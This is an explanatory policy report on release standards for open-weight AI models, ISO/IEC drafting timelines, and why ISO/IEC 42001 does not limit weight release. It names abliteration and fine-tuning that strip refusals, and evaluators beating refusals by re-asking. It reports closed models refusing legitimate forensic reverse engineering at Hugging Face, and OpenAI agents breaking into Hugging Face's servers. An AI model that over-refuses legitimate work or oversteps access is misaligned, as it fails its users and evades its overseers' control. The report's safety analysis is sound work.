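# Standards for Releasing Open-Weight AI Models: Formal International Standards and Interim Measures

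## What is an open-weight release, and what would a standard for it do?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The parameters, or weights, are numbers (billions of them in a large language model) that training adjusts until the model's output is useful. The developer of a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, keeps the weights on its own servers and lets customers use the model over the internet. The Chinese model families DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM are largely open-weight, while OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind have released both kinds. A release standard would set the requirements a model must meet, whoever develops it, before its weights are made available for download.

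"Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open-source". *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, points out that many "open" releases leave out the training data or the full code. Outsiders can then use and change the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch. The weights matter most for safety because they are what a person needs to repurpose the model.

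### What a developer gives up by publishing

A large model is very expensive to train from scratch but cheap to modify afterwards. In fine-tuning, someone briefly continues the training on new examples, such as a law firm's contracts or a hospital's discharge letters, and the weights shift to fit them. A model's safeguards, the measures meant to stop it from helping with harmful tasks, are largely in the same weights. Developers train a model to refuse certain requests, but anyone who holds the weights can train the refusals away. A technique called abliteration stops the model from refusing anything. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Hugging Face, the main model-sharing site, lists more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated".

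Users can also weaken a model's safety training by accident. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning fine-tuning did this, often without any sign in standard evaluations. Sometimes users can overcome a model's refusals without changing its weights. When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran the hacking tests for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused, and the evaluators got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

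People can trick closed models too, but their developers also have defences outside the weights. They can watch for misuse, run a separate filter over requests and answers, ban a user, fix a weakness for everybody at once, or withdraw the model. Anthropic, for instance, oversees the system Claude runs on, so it was able to find, ban and report accounts using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development.

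All of this depends on control over access, which the developer loses once the weights are released. AISI describes the loss as permanent. Copies spread to private machines that nobody monitors, and nobody can recall them. The developer may publish a repaired version, but users don't have to install it, and the old one stays in circulation. A licence is a poor substitute for control. Meta's terms forbade military use of its Llama models, but Chinese researchers allegedly built a military model on Llama anyway.

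A developer can't recall released weights the way a carmaker can recall cars with bad brakes, so any safety checks have to happen before release.

An irreversible release is not necessarily harmful. Özcan and colleagues wrote in mid-2025 that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, and they warned against taking this as evidence of safety. The absence of such misuse is surely some evidence about the safety of the models available then, but it is much weaker evidence about models released a year or more later.

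### What publication is good for

AISI, which studies the risks of AI, also lists several benefits of open-weight models. An organisation can run one on its own machines without sending data to the provider, adapt it to its own task, and rely on a version that no supplier will alter or retire. Some safety research, including some of AISI's own, requires access to the weights. Open-weight models can also be cheaper to run. In AISI's tests, one long simulated attack with a budget of 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models process) cost about $85 with either of two closed Claude models, an estimated $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

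Cheap, adaptable models also let start-ups, schools and governments build on advanced AI without depending on a handful of suppliers. The value of this is hard to estimate because, as Özcan and colleagues note, evidence on open-weight AI itself is limited. The economic figures they found are for open science and open-source software.

Defence is the most contested benefit. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, Hugging Face wanted to use AI to investigate. The safeguards on leading closed models blocked the work because they misclassified reverse engineering as an attack, so Hugging Face turned to open-weight models. That month more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights. The companies acknowledged that the risks are "real and distinct", but argued that defenders need models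 comparable to those of their attackers and that openness helps people find and fix vulnerabilities. Days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputed the claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and said the opposite was at least as likely, CBS News reported. The Hugging Face case is a single episode, and closed developers could respond by giving vetted defenders a less restricted service, though Hugging Face did not have one when it needed it.

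### Between hosted access and full download

Developers can release a model with varying degrees of openness. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, labels the models in its database as unreleased, available through a hosted interface, downloadable with restrictions on use, or downloadable without restrictions. Özcan and colleagues propose adding two intermediate arrangements. In a sandbox, researchers can experiment with a model but never get the raw weights. In a verified-access programme, only credentialed researchers may download the weights, much as the UK Biobank gives medical data only to approved applicants.

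The biggest of these steps is letting the first copy of the weights leave the developer's control. A sandbox keeps the weights with the developer, so it preserves nearly all the defences of a closed model. A verified download puts a copy on someone else's machine, and a single leak from there would make the weights public. Restrictions on use, as the Llama case suggests, do little after that. A standard would therefore have to require most of its checks before the first copy leaves.

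### What a standard is

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) define a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. The three main international standards bodies are ISO, the IEC and the International Telecommunication Union, and CEN and CENELEC do similar work for Europe. A standard adopted by a recognised body such as ISO or CEN is a formal standard. The word is also used more loosely to include the rules of industry consortia and other expert groups. The distinction matters for open weights because a document from a safety institute or a group of companies can serve as a standard for years before any recognised body votes on one. Such a document is called an interim standard.

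Standards are voluntary by default. Roberts and Ziosi's *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, an Oxford study based on interviews with 50 experts in AI standards, distinguishes standards that make products work together from standards that protect third parties. Companies adopt the first kind on their own because incompatible products, such as a train that does not fit the track, earn them nothing. The second kind usually needs pressure from law, reputation or customers. A legislature may write a standard into law or, as the EU does under its AI Act, presume that anyone who follows certain standards has met the corresponding legal duties. A release standard is clearly of the second kind, because most of the damage from misuse of a published model falls on people other than the developer. There is therefore little reason to expect every developer to adopt strict rules without outside pressure.

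Someone also has to check whether a developer meets the standard, which is called conformity assessment. The developer can do this and declare the result itself, or an outside body can do it. Certification is when an independent body does the check and issues a written attestation. Accreditation is when an authority, usually a national one, confirms that the certifier is competent. ISO only writes standards, and separate firms issue the certificates that people loosely call "ISO certification".

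A certificate means different things under a process standard and a performance standard. A process standard governs how an organisation works. For example, a bakery certified to ISO 9001, the standard for quality management, has shown an auditor that it defines its procedures, keeps records and follows up complaints, but the certificate doesn't show that its bread is good. A performance standard governs what a product must achieve. Under a bicycle-helmet standard, a laboratory drops the helmet with a dummy head inside onto an anvil and measures the shock to the head. The helmet fails if the shock exceeds a limit, regardless of how well the factory keeps its records.

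For open-weight models, a process standard might require a developer to carry out a risk assessment before release and name the person who signs it off. A performance standard might require that the model give no more than a stated amount of help with a stated dangerous task, even after evaluators have tried to strip its safeguards. A developer could meet the process standard and still release a dangerous model. The performance standard comes closer to what the public presumably wants, but it needs a trusted test and a numerical limit, which are much harder to agree on.

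### The proposal from the Centre for Future Generations

Özcan and colleagues finished their report in July 2025 and posted it as a preprint in February 2026. They note that no commonly adopted standard says when a developer may publish the weights of an advanced model, so one company can publish what another would withhold as too dangerous. Their example is Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic flagged as potentially posing a high risk of helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's open-weight R1, updated the same month, scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks and came with few constraints. This comparison is limited because general benchmarks do not measure help with weapons, and the report concedes that the two measures do not correspond.

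*Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, an opinion piece by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, describes how OpenAI delayed its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025 and tested it by fine-tuning it for malicious tasks. OpenAI published the model after concluding that it was not substantially more dangerous than models already available. The piece notes that OpenAI made this judgement under its own framework, with no outside oversight. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability without presenting comparable tests, so outsiders could not tell whether they had judged the risk correctly.

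The longer report proposes a tiered system in which a developer must demonstrate safety to release a model more openly, with stricter conditions for more capable models. Ideally, formal global mechanisms such as ISO certification would codify the standards, but the report calls those processes too "sluggish" for the pace of AI. It therefore proposes interim work by two groups that could begin at once. National AI safety institutes would develop risk thresholds and documented test methods. One tool for this is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated purpose. Specialists in fields such as chemical weapons and critical infrastructure would work with the institutes on realistic threat models and benchmarks. This arrangement would follow the example of the Scientific Advisory Board of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical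 Weapons, which regularly reviews what new technology means for the chemical weapons treaty.

This division of labour is sensible, and Roberts and Ziosi reach a similar conclusion from their study of fairness in language models. They argue that formal bodies should handle well-established issues and leave fast-moving technical specifications to newer, more agile partner institutions. Because they studied fairness, their work supports a release standard by analogy. Özcan and colleagues see the institutes' work as filling a gap until a body like ISO can take over. Roberts and Ziosi, however, doubt that formal bodies should ever write the detailed rules for the most advanced systems, so if they are right, the interim arrangement would be permanent.

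Özcan and colleagues do not supply the standard itself. This does not refute their proposal, but it leaves most of the difficult work undone. They do not say how many tiers there should be or which capabilities would put a model in each, and they give no threshold values, list of tests or deadline. They call for "enforceable" standards without saying who would enforce them or what would happen to a developer that published anyway. They also admit that the institutes have different mandates. Singapore's leans towards particular applications, and the direction of the American one was uncertain when they wrote. The plan therefore relies partly on institutes that may not want the job.

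### How much time there is

Whether formal standards are too slow depends on how quickly open-weight models match the abilities of closed ones. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the lag had averaged four months since January. For each day, its researchers took the best open-weight model and found the latest date when the leading model of the time was not significantly better on an index that combines many benchmarks. This test is lenient, because an open-weight model counts as having caught up if it comes out ahead in as few as 5% of the statistical resamples. If its central estimate has to be strictly higher, the lag grows to six months. An earlier Epoch estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

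The true gap may be larger. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune harder to the public ones, and closed laboratories do not release everything they have. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, with the caveat that private tests may exaggerate it when third parties host open-weight models poorly.

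For cyber capabilities alone, AISI estimated in July 2026 that open-weight models lagged closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. On a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI treats the second comparison as weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations, and it warns against applying the cyber result to other capabilities. It also saw closed models make an exceptional jump in April 2026 and could not say whether open-weight models would repeat it.

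Newer figures do not show the gap closing further. In October 2026, Lee and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier on cyber capability. On general capability, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated on 3 December that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind if export controls and measures against copying from closed models prove effective.

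An open-weight model that lags behind closed models can still be dangerous. An October 2026 report in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, describes how GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users into working exploits for roughly $1,000 each. Judging by all the estimates, a standard-setter who sees a worrying ability appear in a closed model probably has three to nine months before a developer can publish the weights of a model that matches it.

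## Why does an international standard take years to write?

Under ISO and IEC rules, a committee has up to three years to bring a new standard to its final vote, and it can ask for a fourth. Open-weight models match a new ability of closed ones within months. Ballots and paperwork, which ISO could shorten, cause some of the delay. More of it comes from getting dozens of countries to agree on a text. For AI, experts also have not settled how to measure what the text covers.

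### From proposal to publication

The main international committee for AI standards is SC 42, part of JTC 1, the information technology committee that ISO and the IEC run jointly. Its members are countries, each represented by a national standards body. Roberts and Ziosi count 45 participating members, which do the work and have one vote each, and 25 observers.

ISO/IEC (2026) set out the procedure in their *Directives, Part 1*. The current edition, which took effect on 5 October 2026, is the first to give both organisations a single set of rules.

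| Stage | What members receive | Time to reply | What it takes to move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | A proposal for new work | 12 weeks, or 8 if the chair shortens it | Two-thirds of the participating members that vote, and a promise of experts from at least four or five of them |
| Preparatory | Working drafts, inside a working group | No fixed period | Consensus in the group |
| Committee | One or more committee drafts | 8 to 16 weeks for each draft | Consensus among participating members, as the chair judges it |
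| Enquiry | The enquiry draft, which goes to all national bodies | 12 weeks | Two-thirds of participating members' votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| Approval | The final draft | 6 weeks | The same double threshold |

A national body, another committee or certain non-voting partner organisations can propose a standard. In a committee as large as SC 42, at least five of the countries that vote for the proposal must each name an expert to help write the document. This requirement is meant to stop countries from approving work that nobody then does.

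A working group then drafts the text. The Directives set no time limit for drafting, apart from the deadline for the whole project. When the group is satisfied, the draft goes to the full committee, where most of the argument between countries takes place. The secretariat has four weeks to compile members' comments, and the committee must respond to every one. If a meeting fails to reach agreement, a new draft goes out within 12 weeks and members comment again, with no limit on the number of rounds.

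ISO and the IEC define consensus as "general agreement, characterized by the absence of sustained opposition" on substantial issues from any important group with a stake in the standard. It does not require unanimity, so opponents have a right to be heard but cannot veto a draft. The committee's leadership decides whether their opposition is serious enough to stop it. If the chair is unsure whether a revised draft has consensus, a two-thirds vote can settle the question.

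In the enquiry vote, abstentions don't count, and votes against count only if they come with technical comments. If only the 45 participating members of SC 42 voted and none abstained, 12 countries would have to vote against a draft to block it.

A draft that passes and needs no technical changes goes straight to publication. If the committee makes technical changes, there is normally a final vote, in which countries can only accept or reject the text as it stands. If they reject it, the committee can rework it, publish it as a lesser kind of document or abandon it.

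### How long the whole thing takes

The office that runs the process cancels a project if the draft has not reached the enquiry vote after 30 months, or if the project has not reached the approval stage after 36 months. A committee working on a standard can ask for one extension of up to 12 months.

Before October 2026, a committee working under the rules that ISO/IEC (2024) issued for JTC 1 could choose a track of 18, 24 or 36 months to publication. On all three tracks, it had to register the enquiry draft 12 months before the end, which left six months for writing on the 18-month track and 24 on the 36-month track. In an ISO planning chart, the last year of the longest track is spent preparing and translating the draft, voting, dealing with comments and processing the text for publication. The faster tracks saved time mostly by giving experts less time to write. ISO also offered to cut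 publication processing by about a third for projects on the 18-month track if the committee submitted the text for publication within 16 months.

ISO's new timeline is hardly stricter for AI standards, although ISO (2026) described it as stricter in the 1 May circular announcing the change. The longest old track allowed 36 months to publication, with a possible nine-month extension. The new rule allows 36 months to reach the final vote, with a possible 12-month extension, and the vote and publication come after that. ISO has removed the 18- and 24-month tracks, but committees must still set target dates as early as they can.

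ISO seems to treat three years as the normal length of a project. An older, undated ISO planner labels three years "Default" and two years "Accelerated". In a July list of new work from ISO (2026), proposals on IT governance and 3D printing were on the 36-month track. These are planning figures and don't show how long finished standards took on average.

These timeframes run from the members' approval of a proposal, so they exclude the proposal ballot and an optional preliminary stage of up to 24 months, which ISO and the IEC intend partly for technologies that are still too immature to standardise. They also exclude interlaboratory testing, in which several laboratories run the same test to see whether they get the same result. That exclusion could matter a great deal for open weights, because a performance standard for releasing a model would need a test that gives similar results in London,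 Beijing and San Francisco, and the time spent checking this would be added to the 36 months.

Once members have approved a proposal, one round of committee comments, the enquiry vote and the final vote take a total of 26 weeks, or a sixth of a three-year project. Between these steps, the secretariats have up to another 48 weeks in total to compile comments, prepare texts and send them out. If they use all of that time, about a year and a half is left for writing and arguing.

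### Two AI standards

ISO/IEC 42001, which sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI work, came out in December 2023. A project that took 36 months would have started in December 2020, and one on the 18-month track in June 2022. On any of the three tracks, members would have approved the project before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

The standard remained useful despite this because it governs an organisation's procedures and contains little about any particular kind of model. Roberts and Ziosi cite it as an international AI standard that companies have begun to use, though their interviewees considered it an exception. Standards that deal more directly with the technology have become outdated faster. Many of the documents on bias assume a system that sorts cases into categories, such as job applicants to interview or reject. A specification on treating unwanted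 bias, published as late as 2024, does not focus on language models, and Roberts and Ziosi question whether it applies to them.

The European case is more worrying because the committee was working to a deadline on standards requested for a specific law. In May 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards to support the AI Act, to be ready by April 2025. Their joint committee, JTC 21, took on the work. It could adopt some international standards unchanged, but Roberts and Ziosi report that others proved inadequate for the Act, so the committee had to write its own.

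JTC 21 missed the deadline. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to speed up the work. A small group of experts would finish the most delayed drafts, and a draft that passed its enquiry vote could go to publication without a second vote. The first of the drafts, on quality management, reached public enquiry only at the end of that month, half a year after the whole set was due.

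The EU then postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring, by at least 16 months to fit the standards' timetable. The duties were to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, moved them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

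During a postponement like this, a bad hiring system can treat people unfairly, but the authorities can still order the company to fix or withdraw the system once the duties apply. If a government postponed a release standard for open-weight models by 16 months, the models published during those months would stay public for good.

### The comparison with AI progress

A common measure of AI progress is the length of the tasks that models can complete. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, records how long skilled people need for a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. More recent progress looks faster. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) estimated a doubling time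 of about four months for a stricter measure that requires success 80% of the time.

Suppose the best model can do one-hour tasks on the day the members approve a 36-month project to write a standard. If the length of tasks models can do doubles every seven months, it will double about five times before the standard is published, reaching about 35 hours, or roughly a working week. If it doubles every four months, it will double nine times and reach 512 hours, or about three months of full-time work.

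A cautious standard-setter would be right not to put much weight on either number. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR (May 2026) calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the best models have already reached that point. Nobody knows whether the trend will hold for another three years. Task length also doesn't measure risk. A model may take only a few seconds to give someone the missing step in making a nerve agent, while reconciling a company's accounts for the year is a long but harmless task.

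The time a standard takes can also be compared with the lag between closed and open-weight models, which avoids relying on task length. Suppose a closed model first shows a dangerous ability in January, SC 42 approves a project the same day, and open-weight models trail by four months. An open-weight model with that ability would be available for download in May. The standard would arrive 36 months after January, or 32 months after the download. Estimates of the lag range from three to nine months, which would make the standard 27 to 33 months late. Under the old 18-month track, with a four-month lag, it would have been 14 months late.

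In fact, the two last votes alone would lose this race. Together they take 18 weeks, and four months is a little over 17.

However, a committee could write a release standard before a dangerous ability appears. The standard could limit how much help any model may give with a certain weapon, and that limit would also apply to models built later. Similarly, a bicycle helmet standard doesn't have to be rewritten whenever a manufacturer brings out a new helmet.

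This reply is a good one for dangers that people can foresee and describe, such as help with known pathogens, but it is weaker for the tests. A helmet laboratory can drop next year's helmet on the same anvil, but a test written for a chatbot that answers questions may miss what an agent can do when it runs laboratory software for a week. The committees that wrote about bias did work in advance, but their documents fitted the systems they knew. Revising a standard also takes time, because a revision is a project with its own 36-month limit.

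### What a faster procedure could fix

Ballots are the easiest thing to cut. Under the new rules, the chair can shorten the proposal ballot by four weeks and skip the committee draft, which saves at least another eight. If the draft needs no technical changes after the enquiry, the committee also avoids the six-week final vote, for a total saving of at least 18 weeks. Translation and editing could presumably go faster too. With determined management, a three-year project might finish most of a year sooner without changing what the countries have to agree on.

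Experts are scarce partly because ISO does not pay the people who write its standards. They depend on their employers or do the work in their spare time. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees contrasted specialists whom large technology companies pay to spend 80 hours a week on standards with civil society experts who struggle to find five hours. Another estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to feel comfortable in the process, which is half the life of a project. People who can't attend regularly drop out, and their replacements reopen questions that the group had nearly settled. Interviewees said efforts to include more people had slowed the work for this reason. Grants and training would help. A shorter deadline would probably make the problem worse, because people with full-time jobs in standardisation cope best with short deadlines.

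Agreement between countries is harder to speed up. Some disagreements come from differences in law and values, which technical work can't resolve. Under a US rule of thumb, a hiring process is suspect if one group's selection rate is below four-fifths of the most favoured group's. An interviewee told Roberts and Ziosi that a system built to a standard with that rule would be illegal in Britain. Countries would similarly disagree over how much risk a release standard should allow, and for whom. ISO could lower its voting thresholds, but outvoted countries would then have less reason to use the standard.

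Rivalry between governments makes this worse in principle. Several of the leading open-weight model families are Chinese and most of the leading closed developers are American, so any limit on releases would affect the two countries' companies differently. Neither country could block a draft with its vote alone. But the standard would be voluntary, and if either country opposed it to the end, few of the developers whose adoption mattered most would follow it. It is difficult to say how much rivalry delays SC 42 today because, as Roberts and Ziosi point out, little public information exists about who proposes and drafts its standards. Their interviewees did describe companies placing experts in several national committees at once, and so influencing more than one country's vote.

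The European experience suggests that rivalry between great powers is not the main cause of delay. JTC 21 did not need agreement from China or the United States, and most of the countries taking part were writing standards for a law they shared. Its standards were still late.

A deeper difficulty is that the science of measuring AI systems is immature. Evaluators of open-weight models do not yet agree on how hard they should try to remove a model's safeguards before declaring it safe, or on how much better than a search engine its advice must be to count as dangerous. Roberts and Ziosi found the same problem in their own field, where researchers have well-tested ways to reduce bias in systems that sort applications but agree much less on what fairness means for systems that write text. A committee that works by consensus can't standardise a method that experts still dispute. Even if ISO halved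 the length of every ballot, countries would be voting on a test they had no good reason to trust.

Secrecy is another problem, one that most standards don't have. Anyone can buy an ISO standard, and dozens of national bodies see the drafts. A test of whether a model helps people make a chemical weapon contains hard questions about how to make one, along with the answers. Publishing the test would give useful material to people who want to make such weapons. It would also let a developer train a model to fail those questions while it remained dangerous in other ways.

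The committee could write the requirement into the standard and leave the test questions with a trusted laboratory. That seems the only workable arrangement, but countries would be voting for a limit measured by a test whose contents most of them could not see, and a government that distrusts the laboratory would have little reason to accept its results. Solving this would take trust between governments, or several laboratories that check one another, because no change in procedure would be enough.

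Quicker rules would fix the delays caused by ballots and paperwork, and more money would ease the shortage of experts. The other causes of delay would remain under any procedure in which many countries must agree on a dangerous and poorly understood subject.

### The case for going slowly

The slow process helps give a standard credibility, which a release standard would need. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees generally thought that ISO and the IEC had a strong reputation with governments and industry because of their established procedures. A company that has to withhold an expensive model has more reason to accept a rule if forty-five countries had the chance to object to it than if a few competitors wrote it in a few months.

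International standards also matter in trade law, because the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade encourages governments to base their technical rules on them. To qualify, a standard must be developed through a process that meets six principles, among them transparency, openness, and impartiality and consensus. A government that restricts a foreign product on the basis of such a standard can more easily deny that it is protecting its own industry. But the agreement lets a country depart from an international standard that would be ineffective or inappropriate for its aims, and Roberts and Ziosi note that national standards diverge in practice. The agreement was also written mainly for goods, so it isn't obvious how it applies to a file that people download for free.

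The long process also gives reviewers many chances to catch a bad test, because a committee must answer every comment and a country must give technical reasons for voting against a draft. A limit set too low would keep useful models from hospitals and small companies, while one set too high would allow dangerous models to be certified. Roberts and Ziosi warn that drafts get less rigorous scrutiny under the existing fast procedures, which creates a risk of corporate capture. This should concern people who fear that release rules would entrench the largest companies, since those companies can most easily supply a finished draft at short notice.

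A standard also has to stay the same for a while to be useful. A laboratory that buys equipment, trains its staff and gets accredited to run a test needs that test to remain unchanged for some years. Developers need to know at the start of a training run what the model will have to pass at the end. Many other documents already change more quickly. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) points to a dataset of more than 1,400 international standards on AI and related subjects, and says that firms no longer know which to follow.

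This defence is weaker in practice than in theory, because small companies, civil society groups and poorer countries take little part in the work. Roberts and Ziosi heard that members from the Global South often abstain because they haven't been able to follow the discussion. Several developers of advanced AI, including OpenAI, were also largely absent. A vote of 45 countries may therefore rest on the work of a much smaller group, which may not include the people who know most about the newest models.

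ISO once tried to write standards for the internet, but companies and engineers backed a newer, faster organisation, the Internet Engineering Task Force. Computers could not connect without following the internet's standards. Because a model works without following a release standard, whoever writes a faster standard for open weights will have to give developers another reason to follow it. Government backing is the best candidate, and standards written through the slow procedure tend to get it.

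## Do existing formal AI standards say when weights may be released?

No existing formal AI standard specifies when weights may be released. The three closest standards, all from SC 42, do not require a developer to withhold a model's weights, however dangerous the model is. Of the three, only ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard, sets requirements. Its guidance mentions "release criteria", but the developer writes those criteria. ISO/IEC 23894 gives advice on managing risk, and ISO/IEC 42005 gives advice on assessing impact.

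### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

ISO/IEC 42001, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), applies to any organisation that provides or uses AI, including sole traders and companies that train their own models. India has an identical national edition, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024).

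Senior managers must adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities and provide resources. The organisation then sets its own risk criteria, which separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. It must assess how each risk could affect the organisation, individuals and society, compare the result with its criteria, and choose measures in response. Designated managers must approve the plan and accept the remaining risk. Internal audits check that the organisation follows both the standard and its own rules.

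ISO/IEC 42001 also requires a developer to assess the consequences of foreseeable misuse. But its requirements don't name any dangerous capabilities or specify how likely or harmful misuse must be before the developer has to withhold a model.

An annex lists 38 controls, and an organisation may leave one out if it gives a reason. The deployment control requires the organisation to document a plan and ensure that the system meets "appropriate requirements" before deployment. According to the accompanying guidance, these can include tests, performance figures, user trials and management sign-off. The guidance also advises considering whether the software and the model are deployed separately, which is the closest the deployment advice comes to addressing open weights. The guidance doesn't prescribe a particular test or passing score. In one example, a company chooses the F1 score, a measure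 that balances false alarms against misses, and sets its own target value.

If a system misses its targets, the guidance advises the organisation to reconsider the intended use, the performance requirements and how it can deal with the effects. A cautious developer would withhold the model, but another could change the performance requirements instead.

Several controls are also written for an organisation that still operates the system. One calls for monitoring, repairs, updates and support, and another for event logs while the system is in use. The guidance on documentation mentions plans for rolling a system back or turning features off. Once an organisation publishes the weights, it can take these steps only for the copies it runs itself, and it can record that the controls don't apply to other copies.

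There is a reasonable case for leaving limits out of a standard like this. A hospital that buys scheduling software and a laboratory that trains language models can both use 42001, and a limit on help with pathogens would be irrelevant to the hospital. ISO presents the standard as a way to manage AI across an organisation and does not claim it covers the details of particular applications.

### How a certified developer could publish a dangerous model

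Suppose a company with a 42001 certificate is about to publish the weights of a new language model.

| What 42001 requires | What the company does |
|---|---|
| Criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable risks | It decides that a model is acceptable if it refuses at least 95% of test requests for help with biological weapons |
| An assessment of foreseeable misuse | It records that someone could remove the refusals and cause deaths, and rates this as unlikely |
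| Measures to treat the risk, with reasons for any listed control left out | It trains the model to refuse, and leaves out monitoring of downloaded copies because it has no way to see them |
| Management's acceptance of the remaining risk | The head of research signs |
| Appropriate requirements met before deployment | The model refuses 98% of the test requests, and the company publishes the weights |

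A week later, a stranger fine-tunes the model to remove its refusals, and it gives a novice detailed help with a pathogen. The company followed its procedure at every step and has the records to prove it. It never tested the model with the refusals removed, because neither its procedure nor ISO/IEC 42001 required it to.

An auditor's one good objection is that "unlikely" is hard to defend when thousands of models with their refusals stripped out are already on Hugging Face. Under 42001, the company must assess the "realistic likelihood" of a risk where it can, using a method that can produce valid results. If the auditor recorded a failure to meet the standard, the company would have to deal with the consequences and consider how to remove the cause. It might add an adversarial fine-tuning test for its next model, but the weights of this one would still be public.

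That objection would not apply to a more honest company that removes the refusals itself, finds that the model then gives dangerous help, and rates misuse as likely. Its criteria could still allow the release because it puts a high value on open research, and its managers could accept the risk. The company would have assessed the danger correctly and published the model anyway, again without breaching ISO/IEC 42001.

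42001 requires an organisation's AI policy to include a commitment to meet applicable requirements. A developer that published weights despite a legal ban would therefore have trouble under 42001 too, although the limit would come from the law.

### What a certificate shows

A 42001 certificate is evidence that an outside auditor found a working system for managing AI, with assigned responsibilities, risk assessments, records and internal audits. It doesn't show that the auditor tested a model, or that any model is safe to publish.

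A certificate may not even cover the part of the company that publishes models, because the company decides which parts of the organisation its management system includes. It could cover a hosted chatbot and leave out the research group that releases weights. Anyone relying on a certificate should read its scope first, and then the statement of applicability, in which the company lists the controls it uses and explains why it left others out. Outsiders may have trouble getting the details, since the company has to make its controls available to interested parties only "as appropriate".

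Roberts and Ziosi cite Anthropic as one of the companies that use 42001. The standard does not require Anthropic to keep its models closed, and a developer that releases its models' weights could hold the same certificate.

The certificate is still worth having. The guidance in 42001 recommends letting staff report concerns anonymously, with protection from reprisals, which could expose a bad release decision before the model is published. After a release, investigators could learn from the records what the company knew and who accepted the risk. Certification would be an improvement for developers that now publish models without presenting any tests for dangerous capabilities. But a government would be making a serious mistake if it accepted a 42001 certificate as proof that a model was safe to release.

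### The advice on risk and impact

ISO/IEC 23894, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management* (2023), adapts ISO's general risk guidelines to AI. Organisations can customise it to their circumstances. A company's governing body decides how much risk the company is willing to take, and managers then identify, assess and treat particular risks.

The general guidelines define risk as a deviation from the organisation's objectives, for better or worse, whereas in most safety standards it means only possible harm. A developer's objectives may include winning users and attracting researchers, and publishing the weights serves both. Although 23894 advises considering effects on safety, security and human rights, developers decide how much importance to give to harm to strangers.

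The same guidance advises developers to track how people go on to use their systems, but notes that contracts or intellectual property rights can hinder this. When weights are open, developers cannot see most of this use.

ISO/IEC 42005, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), gives guidance on assessing how an AI system could affect people and societies. Under the final draft, circulated in January 2025 (ISO/IEC, 2025), an organisation using the standard decides when to carry out an assessment and how much it should cover. The organisation may reserve full assessments for "high-risk" systems if it documents what it means by the term.

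The draft's definition of foreseeable misuse is a poor fit for open weights. It covers unintended uses that result from the "readily predictable behaviour of intended users", wording adapted from an older guide on safety. This clearly includes an elderly patient who misunderstands a chatbot's medical advice, but hardly a terrorist who downloads a model to work on a pathogen. A developer who wanted to leave the terrorist out of the assessment could find support in the definition, although one could argue that offering weights to everybody makes everybody an intended user. The guidance in 42001 is better here because it advises organisations to analyse how "actors" can misuse AI systems, without limiting this to intended users.

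The draft also recommends considering a new assessment when a system or its users change. With open weights, outsiders make most of the changes, so the developer would have to assess likely changes before releasing the weights.

### Auditors, tests and work in progress

SC 42 also works on auditing and testing. ISO/IEC 42006 covers the bodies that certify organisations against 42001. Better auditors might catch the unrealistic rating in the example above, but they could hold the company only to 42001 and its own rules. The ISO/IEC 42119 series covers AI testing. An agreed test method would help with a release standard, but the standard would still need to set a limit for release.

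Roberts and Ziosi describe two projects relevant to the newest models. The first updates ISO/IEC 22989, which defines basic AI terms, to cover advanced AI. The second, P3419, will set criteria for evaluating large language models. It comes from the IEEE, an engineers' association that writes its own standards. Shared terms and evaluation criteria would make a release standard easier to write, but as Roberts and Ziosi describe them, neither project would limit what a developer may publish.

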